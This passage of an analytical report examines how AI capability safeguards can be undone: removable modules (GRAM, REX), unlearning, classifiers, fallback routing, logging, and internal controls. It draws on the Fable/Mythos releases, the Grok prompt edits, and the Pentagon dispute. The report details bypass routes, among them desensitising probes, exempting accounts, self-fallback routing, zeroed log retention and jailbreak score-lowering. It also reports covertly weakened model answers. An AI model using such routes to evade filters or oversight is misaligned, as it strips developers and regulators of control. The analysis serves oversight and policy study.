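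h_out = m₁·E₁(h_in) + m₂·E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

where h_in is what the layer receives, E₁ is the core, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is a switch with the value 1 or 0, and m₁ is always 1.

During training, the label on each batch determines which parts of the model are on. For a batch of virology papers, the program turns on the core and the virology module, and the model uses both to predict the text. The program then always updates the virology module, but it updates the core and the other shared weights only with a probability that the developer chooses. In the main experiment in Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the shared weights were updated on about half of these batches, although the paper describes them as frozen on such text.

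For each batch of general text, the program turns on the core and updates it. In a fifth of these batches, it also turns on and updates one module chosen at random, so that the model handles general text equally well with or without a module.

After training, the developer chooses which modules to switch on for each deployment. A hospital laboratory might get the core plus the virology module, while the public gets only the core. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 combinations from one training run, whereas data filtering would need a separate run for each combination.

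### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues judge the result by loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Raw losses are hard to compare because improvement slows as training goes on, and a small difference late in training can represent a great deal of computing. They therefore convert each loss into a compute ratio:

compute ratio = (training steps the ordinary model needed to reach this loss) ÷ (training steps in the ordinary model's full run)

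The ordinary model is trained on all the data and has no modules. The researchers record its loss on each subject throughout training and fit a smooth curve, L(s) = A·(s + s₀)^(−α), where s is the number of training steps. They then solve for the s that corresponds to a given loss.

Suppose the ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps, and its loss curve on virology papers has A = 10, α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0. Its final loss is 10 × 100,000^(−0.1), or about 3.16. A GRAM model with virology switched off has a loss of 3.33 on the same papers. The ordinary model reached that loss at step 60,000, so the compute ratio is 60,000 ÷ 100,000 = 0.60.

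In this example, a ratio of 0.60 corresponds to a loss only about 5% higher, so it doesn't mean that the model has lost 40% of its virology knowledge. Even perfect removal would not bring the ratio to zero, because much of any virology paper is ordinary scientific English, which a model can predict without knowing any virology. A better comparison is the ratio for a model whose developer filtered the subject out of the training data.

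### What the tests found

On a collection of children's stories with 48 topics, a small GRAM model with a topic switched off had an average ratio of 0.77 on that topic, compared with 0.78 for filtered models. Given an opening in which a boy hears a strange whirring outside his house, the model wrote about an alien when the alien module was on and about tiny farm robots when it was off.

The main experiment used a model with 800 million weights, 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each sensitive subject. GRAM again came close to filtering, on the subjects it kept and on those it removed, with a fifth of the compute needed to train five filtered models. So did a simpler method called LoRA, in which the researchers trained a model on general text alone and then trained a small add-on for each subject. GRAM did better when they switched on several subjects at once.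 Combining several LoRA add-ons made the model worse at everything.

GRAM had its clearest advantage when labels were missing. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the data and trained models with 400 million weights. The filtered model learned from the unlabelled half as if it were general text, and its compute ratio on the sensitive subjects was 0.85. GRAM kept every module on for unlabelled batches and updated all of them. After the researchers switched the modules off, its ratio was 0.60. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against the filtered model's 0.99. As with SGTM, the modules seem to absorb unlabelled text on their own subjects. But the researchers removed labels at random, and a real classifier is more likely to miss particular kinds of text, such as papers in unusual languages or formats. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

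GRAM also tested filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As models grew, the compute ratio on removed subjects fell, so removal looked more complete, but the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones. The two largest sizes had only one training run each.

To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 512 passages from a removed subject, about 0.5 million tokens. GRAM and filtering resisted this about equally well, while a model treated with an unlearning method recovered most of what it had lost. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used nearly 600 times as much text, so this test is little guide to how the methods would fare against a determined attacker. The researchers also used the same amount of text at every model size. This was roughly a fifth of the original training text on the subject for the smallest model and about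 0.2% for the largest, which may explain much of why larger models appeared more resistant.

Roland and colleagues don't know how instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant, would affect the separation between core and modules. They measured only how well the models predict text, not whether they can do dangerous tasks. Some sensitive knowledge may also overlap so much with general knowledge that no method can separate the two. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

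### Deleting a module and switching it off

In a further experiment, Roland and colleagues replaced the on/off switch for one module with a dial:

h_out = core(h_in) + t·module(h_in)

At t = 0, the module contributes nothing. As t rose to 1 on the virology module, the compute ratio on virology climbed steadily to about 0.98, while performance on general text stayed the same. Raising t required no training. The virology module has 49.2 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at 16 bits each. An employee with copies of the core and the module could restore the capability in the time it takes to load a small file.

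Someone who has only the core must train a replacement for the deleted module, and the LoRA results give a rough idea of how much data that takes. The LoRA add-ons started from a model that had seen only general text, and training them on about 40 million tokens of virology, mixed with some general text, brought the model to a ratio of about 0.95. That is about 80 times the data used in the recovery test, but a tiny fraction of the data used to train the model. Deleting a module therefore makes recovery difficult mainly for people who lack good text on the subject, which fits O'Brien and colleagues' guess about where attackers would struggle.

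*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (June 2026) applies the same kind of switch to individual sources. Each source, such as a Wikipedia article, gets its own set of units, and switching them off suppresses most facts that appeared only in that source. The weights don't change, so switching the units back on restores the facts.

GRAM and SGTM have to be part of pre-training, but *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to add removable parts to finished models. The method, REX, was applied to mixture-of-experts models, which divide the feed-forward block into many small blocks called experts and use a few of them for each token. REX adds eight new experts to each layer and trains only those on the dangerous text, while the original experts are trained on general text. The developer then removes the new experts and applies a light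 round of RMU to the remaining model. A model with 35 billion weights scored 83.2% on the WMDP biology questions originally, 32.4% without the new experts, and 80.8% after they were put back.

On another model, cutting out the experts lowered the score only from 79.4% to 64.3%, and the RMU step brought it down to 29.6%. Jin and colleagues also report that the 35-billion-weight model reached only 42.8% after 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, against 78.3% for a model treated with RMU alone. But they did that fine-tuning with the new experts attached and cut them out afterwards. That procedure suits a developer finishing its own model, but someone who downloads the public version has no such experts to attach, so the 42.8% doesn't show how well that version would resist further training.

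A user of the developer's chatbot can't tell whether a module has been deleted or only disabled. The official in the nerve-agent example may not be able to either. If the developer stores the core and the modules in one file, that file's hash is the same whether the chemistry module is on or off. Deleting the module changes the hash, but she can't tell from the new hash whether anyone kept a copy. Under Jin and colleagues' plan, the developer keeps the removed experts to serve authorised users.

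## Filters around the model and the settings that control them

Anthropic relies largely on filters and settings, rather than removable modules like GRAM's, to control the dangerous abilities of its strongest commercial models. These controls do not remove anything the model has learned.

### Following one request

When a customer pastes code into a chatbot and asks whether an attacker could exploit it, her request may pass through seven stages before she reads an answer. One small change at any stage could disable the protection there. Most of the details below come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the tests and safeguards for the company's models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

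The service first places its system instructions before her question. On a broad test of harmful requests, Fable 5 avoided helping 96.9% of the time without such instructions and 98.5% of the time with the ones Anthropic uses on its website. The instructions roughly halved the number of harmful answers, but they also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0.01% to 0.49%. An employee could undo both effects by deleting the instructions. The customer would probably not notice, since only one or two answers in a hundred would change.

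A classifier may then check the request. Running a large classifier on every request takes a lot of computing power, so Anthropic checks for cyberattacks in two steps. A probe, a small detector trained on the model's activations, screens all traffic while the model processes it. It passes suspicious conversations to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether the service blocks the request. If the probe passed on 20,000 of a hypothetical million requests, the classifier would never receive the other 980,000. Making the probe much less sensitive would therefore effectively disable the classifier too, even though both programs would still be running. The customer would notice only if the service answered something it used to block.

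The third stage is the model, which a routing setting selects. The model's own safeguard is its refusal training, which seems to provide nearly all the protection against ordinary harmful requests. On the same broad test, Mythos 5 with no filters avoided helping 97.1% of the time, about the same as Fable 5 with its filters on. The filters matter for the few subjects they cover. Someone could bypass the refusal training by entering the name of a less restricted model in the routing setting, and the customer might at most notice a different style.

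While the model is running, the service can also change its activations, which is known as steering:

h′ = h + λ·v

Here h is a layer's activations, v is a direction associated with some behaviour, and λ sets the strength of the steering. Kuo and colleagues blocked the direction associated with refusal, whereas a developer can use steering to strengthen refusal or to make the model worse at a task. Setting λ to zero turns steering off and leaves the weights as they were. The customer probably wouldn't notice when steering was turned on or off, because a steered model still gives answers, though different ones.

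*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the first version of the system card announced covert safeguards for Fable 5. Anthropic would modify some queries and steer the model so that it would not help build frontier language models. The listed methods also included small sets of add-on weights. Anthropic expected these measures to affect about 0.03% of traffic and otherwise to have "minimal behavioral impact," a phrase Mowshowitz quotes from the card in the same article. Users could not check this, because they could not tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary bad one. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that critics expected a tool either to do what they asked or to tell them it wouldn't. Within 48 hours, Anthropic replaced the covert measures with a visible switch to another model.

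An output classifier checks what the model writes, which helps when a harmless-looking question produces a dangerous answer. Someone could disable it for everyone by setting it to log dangerous answers without blocking them, or for one customer by adding their account to an exemption list. In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described exempting some users from its output classifiers after manually checking their organisations and information security. A customer whose answers had never been blocked would have no reason to notice that the classifier was disabled.

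If a classifier flags a request, the request goes to the fallback stage. In Anthropic's own apps, a less capable model answers and the customer sees a notice naming it. Businesses that connect their software directly to the model get a block and a reason code by default, but can choose to have another model answer instead. They might not tell their own customers. An employee could defeat this stage by naming the stronger model as its own fallback. The classifier would still flag requests and the logs would look normal, but the stronger model would answer every flagged request in full. A customer who read the notice closely might spot the wrong name.

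The last stage is logging. Anthropic keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks spread over many requests that look harmless one at a time. If someone set the retention period to zero, the filters would still block requests and customers would see no difference, but the company could no longer look for such attacks or show an auditor what the filters had done. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announces a system in which large customers store these records in their own cloud accounts and, by default, do any human review themselves. This protects their privacy, but an auditor may have to ask each customer for its records.

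### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier typically gives each request a score, say from 0 to 1, and the service blocks the request if the score reaches a threshold. The table shows an invented classifier at five thresholds, applied to 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked |
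|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99 | 1 | 600 |
| 0.30 | 96 | 4 | 200 |
| 0.60 | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| 0.90 | 35 | 65 | 5 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 96 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.10 to 0.30 may well be reasonable, since the filter then blocks 400 fewer harmless requests and lets through three more harmful ones. At 0.99 the filter is nearly useless, but the program is still running, the classifier's file has the same hash as before, and the most blatant requests are still blocked. An inspector who tried a few of those might see them all blocked. To catch the change, she would have to read the threshold or test the filter with less obvious requests.

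Anthropic describes a scale that runs from clearly benign requests, through ambiguous ones that could serve attack or defence, to clearly harmful ones. It aims to block the ambiguous and harmful requests, and the safety margin means that some benign ones are blocked too. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. For example, if clever wording lowers a harmful request's score from 0.70 to 0.45, the request gets past a threshold of 0.60 but not one of 0.30. With a wide margin, a jailbreak that lowers scores only a little gains access to requests that were probably harmless anyway, and Anthropic calls such a jailbreak minor. The worst kind, a universal jailbreak, gives access to a whole class of harmful behaviour.

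A developer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, training a more accurate classifier, or changing the rules about what to block. Outsiders see fewer blocked requests in all three cases, but only a more accurate classifier avoids letting through more of the requests the filter was originally meant to block. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its cybersecurity filters would interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often per session, partly because it had decided to let the model search for software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that an attacker could use. The company did not say how much of the reduction came from this decision and how much from better accuracy.

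### One model under two names

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Fable 5. If its classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered it instead. The classifiers also checked for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers to train its own.

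Such fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, and Anthropic says that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The Hacker News points out that the 5% includes justified blocks, so it is only an upper limit on the share of sessions with false alarms. The figure is also an average over all users, and with the wide safety margin at launch, a biologist would have triggered the fallback constantly and a novelist hardly ever.

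Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards on Mythos 5 for a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run critical infrastructure, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It also planned a programme that would do the opposite for biology researchers, turning off the biology and chemistry safeguards and keeping the cybersecurity ones on. The same weights file would thus serve at least three groups under different rules.

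The settings greatly affect what a user can do. In one test, Anthropic gave its models known crashes in the Firefox browser and asked them to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. The test left out some of the browser's usual defences, so real attacks would be harder. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, but Anthropic expects its users to do only about as well as Opus 4.8 users on such tasks, because Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests.

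That comparison depends on the classifiers catching the requests. In a different exploit-writing test, they flagged 407 of 410 sessions, but only after 27 turns on average, and the test did not include attempts to avoid detection. The UK's AI Security Institute did try to defeat the filters, and got answers to single harmful questions within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of a longer attack, though not reliably a complete one.

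A public contest with prizes for jailbreaks drew about 100,000 attempts, which produced two successes on individual tasks and no universal jailbreak. But contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar filters, and they could not fully automate their attempts. Anthropic expected the filters to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. It planned to strengthen them quickly if anyone published a universal jailbreak, so part of the protection depended on how fast its staff could respond.

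### The June suspension

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government placed export controls on both models, which barred foreign nationals from using them. It did so because of the bypass Amazon researchers had found, although Anthropic later said weaker models could produce the same results. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they connected, so it suspended both models for everyone. *Fables return and fallout* calls this the first time government intervention led to the suspension of general access to a model.

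The software developer Simon Willison happened to be running a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The log in *13th June 2026* (Willison, 2026) shows a normal reply just before 6:58 pm Pacific time and, a minute later, an error message recommending Opus 4.8. For this user, the model became unavailable within about a minute, and the error message made the change obvious.

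Restoring the model took longer. Anthropic trained its new classifier while it reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon. The government let some US organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the stricter classifier. Retraining the classifier was quick. It took at most the 18 days that the controls lasted, and that period also included negotiations.

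Users often mistook the stricter filter for a change to the model, even though Anthropic had announced the extra false alarms and said that users would see a notice each time. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), many believed that Fable 5 had come back less intelligent. An outside testing company needed a day to establish that the weights were the same and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

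Two months later, on 1 September, Anthropic loosened the rules with version 5.1. It allowed any user to search for vulnerabilities, which was close to what the Amazon report had been about. It still sent to an Opus model any requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests, or scan programs without their source code. The company may have had good reasons for the change, since finding flaws is a routine part of defending software.

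### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 again share one set of weights, but this time Anthropic published a score for each on the same programming test, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its filters on, and paddo blames the gap on cybersecurity filters interrupting unrelated tasks. If so, outsiders can use comparisons like this to estimate roughly how much the filters hinder legitimate users, though they are little help in judging how well the filters stop harmful ones.

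The fallback had changed too. Opus 5 was already answering the biology requests, but cybersecurity requests still went to the less capable Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not explain the difference. A fallback protects people only if the fallback model is too weak to help an attacker or has good filters of its own. Paddo also reports that in every successful attack on Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's tests, the fallback model had produced the answer. An inspector would therefore need to test the fallback model as well as the main one.

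In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misaligned behaviour from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests. Filters designed to catch dangerous requests from users may do little about that risk. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic decides which filters to switch on by judging the model's risk level. It judged that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the next level and kept the safeguards it had used for Mythos 5. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that the company disclosed no independent assessment of this risk, even though its judgement relied largely on subjective evidence.

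Version 5.2, released on 9 November, kept the same arrangement. Anthropic offers Fable to all users and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The system card describes a single underlying model. Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the only difference is Mythos's more permissive safeguards, mainly in those two fields.

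By then, the Opus models were no longer clearly the weak alternative. In the results on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page, the newest of them, Opus 5.5, scored 67.6% on a cybersecurity test with its safeguards off, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. On a protein design test, Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% and Mythos 5.1 scored 79.1%. Within about two months, the cheaper model had overtaken one that Anthropic considered too dangerous to offer without vetting. If the company used Opus 5.5 as a fallback, it would have to rely on that model's own filters for protection, because the model's abilities would no longer be limited enough to provide it.

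### Access for vetted users

Anthropic now runs two programmes for customers with a legitimate need for what the filters block. The Cyber Verification Program covers defensive security work, and by November it included Opus and Sonnet models as well as Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives researchers more permissive biology filters and leaves all other filters in place. Its members use Mythos 5.1, although in June Anthropic had described the planned biology programme as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. An auditor therefore can't rely on the product name to tell which filters are on, and would need the actual settings for each group of customers.

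These programmes judge the customer instead of each request. That can be more accurate, because a classifier's only input is the text, and a security engineer and a criminal may type the same words. But one vetting mistake or stolen account could give the wrong person access to everything the programme unlocks. The filters that stay on for vetted biologists would limit the damage, as would logs if someone reviews them.

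OpenAI has a similar arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that it gives unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted security researchers, government partners and corporate partners. Anthropic's November comparison includes an OpenAI model called GPT-6 Cyber, listed separately from the general GPT-6 Astra. The name could mean that OpenAI trained a separate model, or that it offers the same weights with fewer filters, as Anthropic does. An inspector could check this by comparing the hashes of the two weights files. If they differed, she would then have to ask whether the public version lacked the skills or merely refused to use them. (The two companies' scores on the cybersecurity test are no help, because each company used its own tasks.)

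### The case for filters and the case against

Supporters of this design can point to the repair in June. Changing the main model instead might have taken longer and damaged other skills, as unlearning often does. Filters also leave the model's abilities intact for people who need them. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used an earlier Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software, according to The Hacker News.

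Filters annoy customers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), the founder of a company that routes customers' requests to different AI models says his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because the filters interrupted them. But the biology update in August suggests Anthropic can remove many of these interruptions without giving up the protection.

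The main argument against filters is that they leave the dangerous capability intact in the model. Anyone who can change the right setting gets full access to it, without fine-tuning or dangerous training data. This could be an employee acting without permission, or the company itself if it decides to loosen its rules. Filters also do nothing against someone who steals the weights. In its June system card, Anthropic estimated that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting at Mythos 5's unprotected biological capabilities, for example by stealing the weights, but it did not think such attackers were making this a priority. Removing the knowledge from the weights, if it worked, would help against theft, but only if the thief could not also steal an older copy or a separate module that still contained the knowledge.

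Quick repair also makes a filter harder to verify, because each repair makes earlier test results less useful. According to the system card, Anthropic updates its system instructions and classifier settings on a different schedule from its models, and the results for Fable 5 are "a point-in-time snapshot as of early June 2026". By 1 July the company had replaced the cybersecurity classifier, so a regulator using the June results would have been relying on tests of a filter no longer in use.

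## Who can undo each measure, and at what cost

### Seven measures and three kinds of people

The table compares a developer acting officially, an insider acting alone and without authority, and a thief who has the public model's weights and some chips to run them on, but nothing else from the developer. Entries marked with an asterisk rest on an experiment or a recorded event, and the rest are inferences from how each measure works.

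| Measure | Who | Access needed | Work needed | Time | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Developer | An older checkpoint, or the current weights | Load the older file, or fine-tune briefly* | Minutes to hours | New hash, internal records |
| | Insider | The same, plus permission to put a file into service | The same* | Minutes to hours | New hash, log entries |
| | Thief | The stolen file | Eight training steps, or one edit without training* | Minutes to hours | None the developer can see |
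| Unlearning | Developer | The checkpoint from before unlearning | Load it | Minutes | New hash, internal records |
| | Insider | The same, plus permission to put it into service | Load it | Minutes | New hash, log entries |
| | Thief | The stolen file | Fine-tune on ten harmless samples* | Minutes to hours | None the developer can see |
| Filtered data | Developer | An unfiltered model, or the removed text | Load the model, or train on the text | Minutes, or days to months | New hash, heavy use of chips if it trains |
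| | Insider | The same, without anyone asking why | The same | Minutes, or days to months | The same, and harder to explain |
| | Thief | The stolen file and good text on the subject | Long fine-tuning* | 17 hours in the main test* | None the developer can see |
| Detachable module | Developer | The module | Switch it on, no training* | Minutes | Changed setting, perhaps the same hash |
| | Insider | The module and the live settings | The same* | Minutes | Log entry |
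| | Thief | The module, if it was in the stolen file | Switch it on*, or train a replacement | Minutes, or hours and more | None the developer can see |
| Classifier | Developer | Live settings | Raise the threshold or switch it off | Minutes | Log entry, fewer blocks |
| | Insider | Live settings | Exempt one account | Minutes | Log entry |
| | Thief | None | None, the filter is not in the file | None | None |
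| Access setting | Developer | Account settings | Change who gets which model | About a minute* | A notice, if the developer shows one* |
| | Insider | Account settings | Add one account to a list | Minutes | Log entry |
| | Thief | None | None | None | None |
| System instructions | Developer | The text | Edit a line* | Minutes | A change in the answers* |
| | Insider | The text, and a way round any review* | Edit a line* | Minutes | The same* |
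| | Thief | None | None | None | None |

The recovery experiments behind the asterisks used models with eight billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the ones the big companies sell. The times are the least reliable entries. The figure of "about a minute" comes from Willison's log of one user losing access. Loading a different model onto thousands of machines would take longer than loading it onto one.

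Data filtering is the only measure in the table that would clearly take a thief much work to undo, unless the developer also kept a detachable module out of the stolen file. The developer can undo almost every measure in minutes. An insider can do most of what the developer can, but has to get past the company's controls and has a reason to hide the traces. An insider who can copy the weights can also steal them and undo the measures outside the company, as a thief would.

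### What the developer still has on file

During training, engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, so they can restart after a hardware failure. A developer that applies unlearning will therefore normally have a checkpoint from just before it. The developer may also have kept a version that never had refusal training, which testers use to find out the worst the model could do, and the text it filtered out of the training data.

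These files change what a robust removal is worth. Roughly,

cost to the developer = min(load an old file, attack the new model, train again)

cost to the thief = min(attack the new model, train again)

Suppose the developer can load the old checkpoint in ten minutes, while a thief with only the new model would need 5,000 hours of computing on one chip to recover the capability. If researchers make the unlearning a hundred times more robust, the thief would need 500,000 hours, or the number needed to train a new model if that is lower, but the developer would still need ten minutes. Tests like those of Łucki and colleagues or O'Brien and colleagues measure how much computing the thief would need. The official in the nerve-agent example can learn almost nothing from them about how easily the developer could restore the capability.

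The gap narrows if the developer filtered the data before training and never trained an unfiltered version of the model. It then has no unfiltered version to load and has to teach the model the missing subject, as an outsider would. It would still have far more chips than most outsiders, and it would have the removed text unless it deleted that too. But many developers will also have an older model trained on unfiltered data, which may be good enough for the dangerous task.

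Developers have good reasons to keep old files. Engineers need them to find out when a fault appeared, and a company may need to return to last week's model if this week's is worse, or may use an older model as a fallback, as Anthropic does. The official could more reasonably ask for a list of every file that still has the nerve-agent capability, including who can read each file and which services can load it, though she would have to take the developer's word that the list was complete.

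### The edits to Grok

The clearest public record of insiders and managers changing a safeguard concerns the system instructions for Grok, and much of it comes from Grok's maker, xAI. In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking for confirmation and that the company removed it after users pointed it out.

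The second case was more serious. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on the social network X. The next day, xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had bypassed the company's existing review process for such changes. xAI did not name the person.

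xAI promised to publish Grok's system instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that anyone could read each change. It also promised to add checks so that no employee could edit the instructions without review, and to set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

In July, Grok gave antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. xAI apologised on 12 July and traced the answers to an update in the software that feeds the bot, which it said was separate from the underlying language model. The lines it blamed included one telling Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct and another telling it to match the tone of the post it was answering. The update was live for 16 hours.

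This time xAI did not blame a rogue employee, so the update may well have passed whatever review was in place, since reviewers can approve bad changes. If the monitoring team was working by then, it didn't get the update withdrawn for most of a day. Publication had some effect, because outsiders used the instructions xAI had put on GitHub to find a line in July encouraging "politically incorrect" claims and to see that the company had removed it. xAI did not report in its July statement how the new review checks had performed, so the promise most relevant to a lone insider has the least public evidence behind it.

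### Controls inside the company

Suppose an engineer wants to exempt a friend's account from the nerve-agent filter. The simplest control is to separate permissions, so that the people who write the filter's rules can't deploy them and the people who run the servers can't edit them. This stops the engineer if she has only one of the two permissions, but not her managers, who can give themselves both or tell the people who hold them what to do.

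Under two-person approval, the system refuses a change until a second person agrees to it. If 40 engineers can change the filter and each has a 1% chance, in a given year, of being willing to do so improperly, the chance that at least one is willing is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The chance that at least two are willing is about 6%, and those two would still have to find each other. Much of this protection is lost if approvers click "yes" without reading, and all of it is lost if there is a way around the system, as there was at xAI. Two-person approval also offers little protection against an order from the top, because both people work for whoever gave it.

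Signed releases guard against someone swapping a file. After the company approves a model, filter or set of instructions, a program takes the file's hash and uses a secret key to produce a signature. Each server checks the signature before loading the file and refuses anything without a valid one. The engineer can no longer load an old checkpoint unless she can use the key or alter the program that checks signatures. For this to work, the servers must also reject old files that the company signed. The settings need signatures too, or she can change the threshold instead. Managers control the key, so a release they order will have a valid signature.

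A log can make a change hard to hide, though it can't prevent one. In a common design, each entry includes the hash of the previous entry. If an engineer deletes entry 212, entry 213 no longer matches the entry before it, and she has to rewrite every later entry to hide the deletion. Someone with full control of the log could do that, so the company needs to regularly send the latest hash somewhere she can't alter it. The log is useful against management only if those hashes are kept outside the company or by people willing to refuse an order to change them.

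Unlike most measures, deleting old copies of a model constrains both the engineer and the chief executive, because neither can load a file that no longer exists. It is hard to confirm that every copy is gone, since some may remain in backups, with a cloud provider or on the engineer's own disk. Deletion also leaves the company unable to return to the old version, though management can order a new training run if it has the data.

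Protected reporting, which lets employees tell a regulator or an independent board about a change without losing their jobs, is the only one of these controls aimed mainly at management. It works only if someone knows about the change and can show that it happened. A regulator would probably never hear about a secret exemption involving one engineer through protected reporting, but might hear about an order that ten people had to carry out. The other controls help by requiring more people to take part, which creates more potential witnesses, and the log gives those witnesses evidence. None of these controls prevents a company from openly dropping a safeguard, which it may be entitled to do.

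### The Pentagon dispute

Customers that rely on a model also want to know that the supplier can't change it against their wishes. In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, saw Anthropic as a supplier that might make such changes.

The department had been using Claude Gov, a set of national security models, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the department used the models. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave prompts a risk score, but it couldn't block anything and Anthropic couldn't read the scores. The department could have broken the terms without undoing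 any technical measure, and Anthropic might never have known.

In January 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, directed that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two limits. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk, and that week the department ordered its products removed within 180 days. The reasons came mostly from a memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the appeals court's opinion in No. 26-1049, reports that Michael cited Anthropic's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". He also wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation raised doubts about whether the company would make its software stop working. The district court found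 no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop that use, and the company's chief executive had told the department he did not object to it.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) denies that the company has a "back door or remote kill switch". Once a model is running inside a secure government system, the company argues, its staff can't log in, change the model or shut it down. An update means training a new model and replacing the old one, and the department can test the replacement first. Michael had pointed to Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company answered that only the department could give them access, and that they would work under its supervision.

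The government then changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael called it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and government lawyers later argued that the real danger was a "poisoned" new version. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated the change as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. It ruled for Anthropic on 27 August under a law that defines the risk as sabotage or similar subversion by an adversary. It also found that the government had punished the company for its speech. But the court accepted that many suppliers of defence software could try to slip an unwanted function into an update without detection.

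On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a broader 2018 law. Judge Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, read the law to cover the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". On the kill switch, the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber".

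Judge Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she took it to mean deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the word does not cover a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The two courts applied different laws, and the majority said that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower one. Their accounts of the technology are also compatible. Anthropic's denial is about the copy already running, which a customer can check by comparing hashes. The majority was worried about the next version, which will have a new hash even if the supplier is honest. A customer can avoid that risk by keeping the old model, but only by giving up every improvement, including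 better safeguards. A customer that updates has to rely on testing. The department and its cloud providers do test new versions, and the California court noted that the department hadn't explained in the record why such tests would miss hidden changes.

Anthropic proposed narrower remedies, such as acceptance criteria for new models and limits on particular missions. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer argued at the May hearing that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs. The majority accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. That may be legally correct, but it doesn't settle whether acceptance tests would have been enough to manage the risk.

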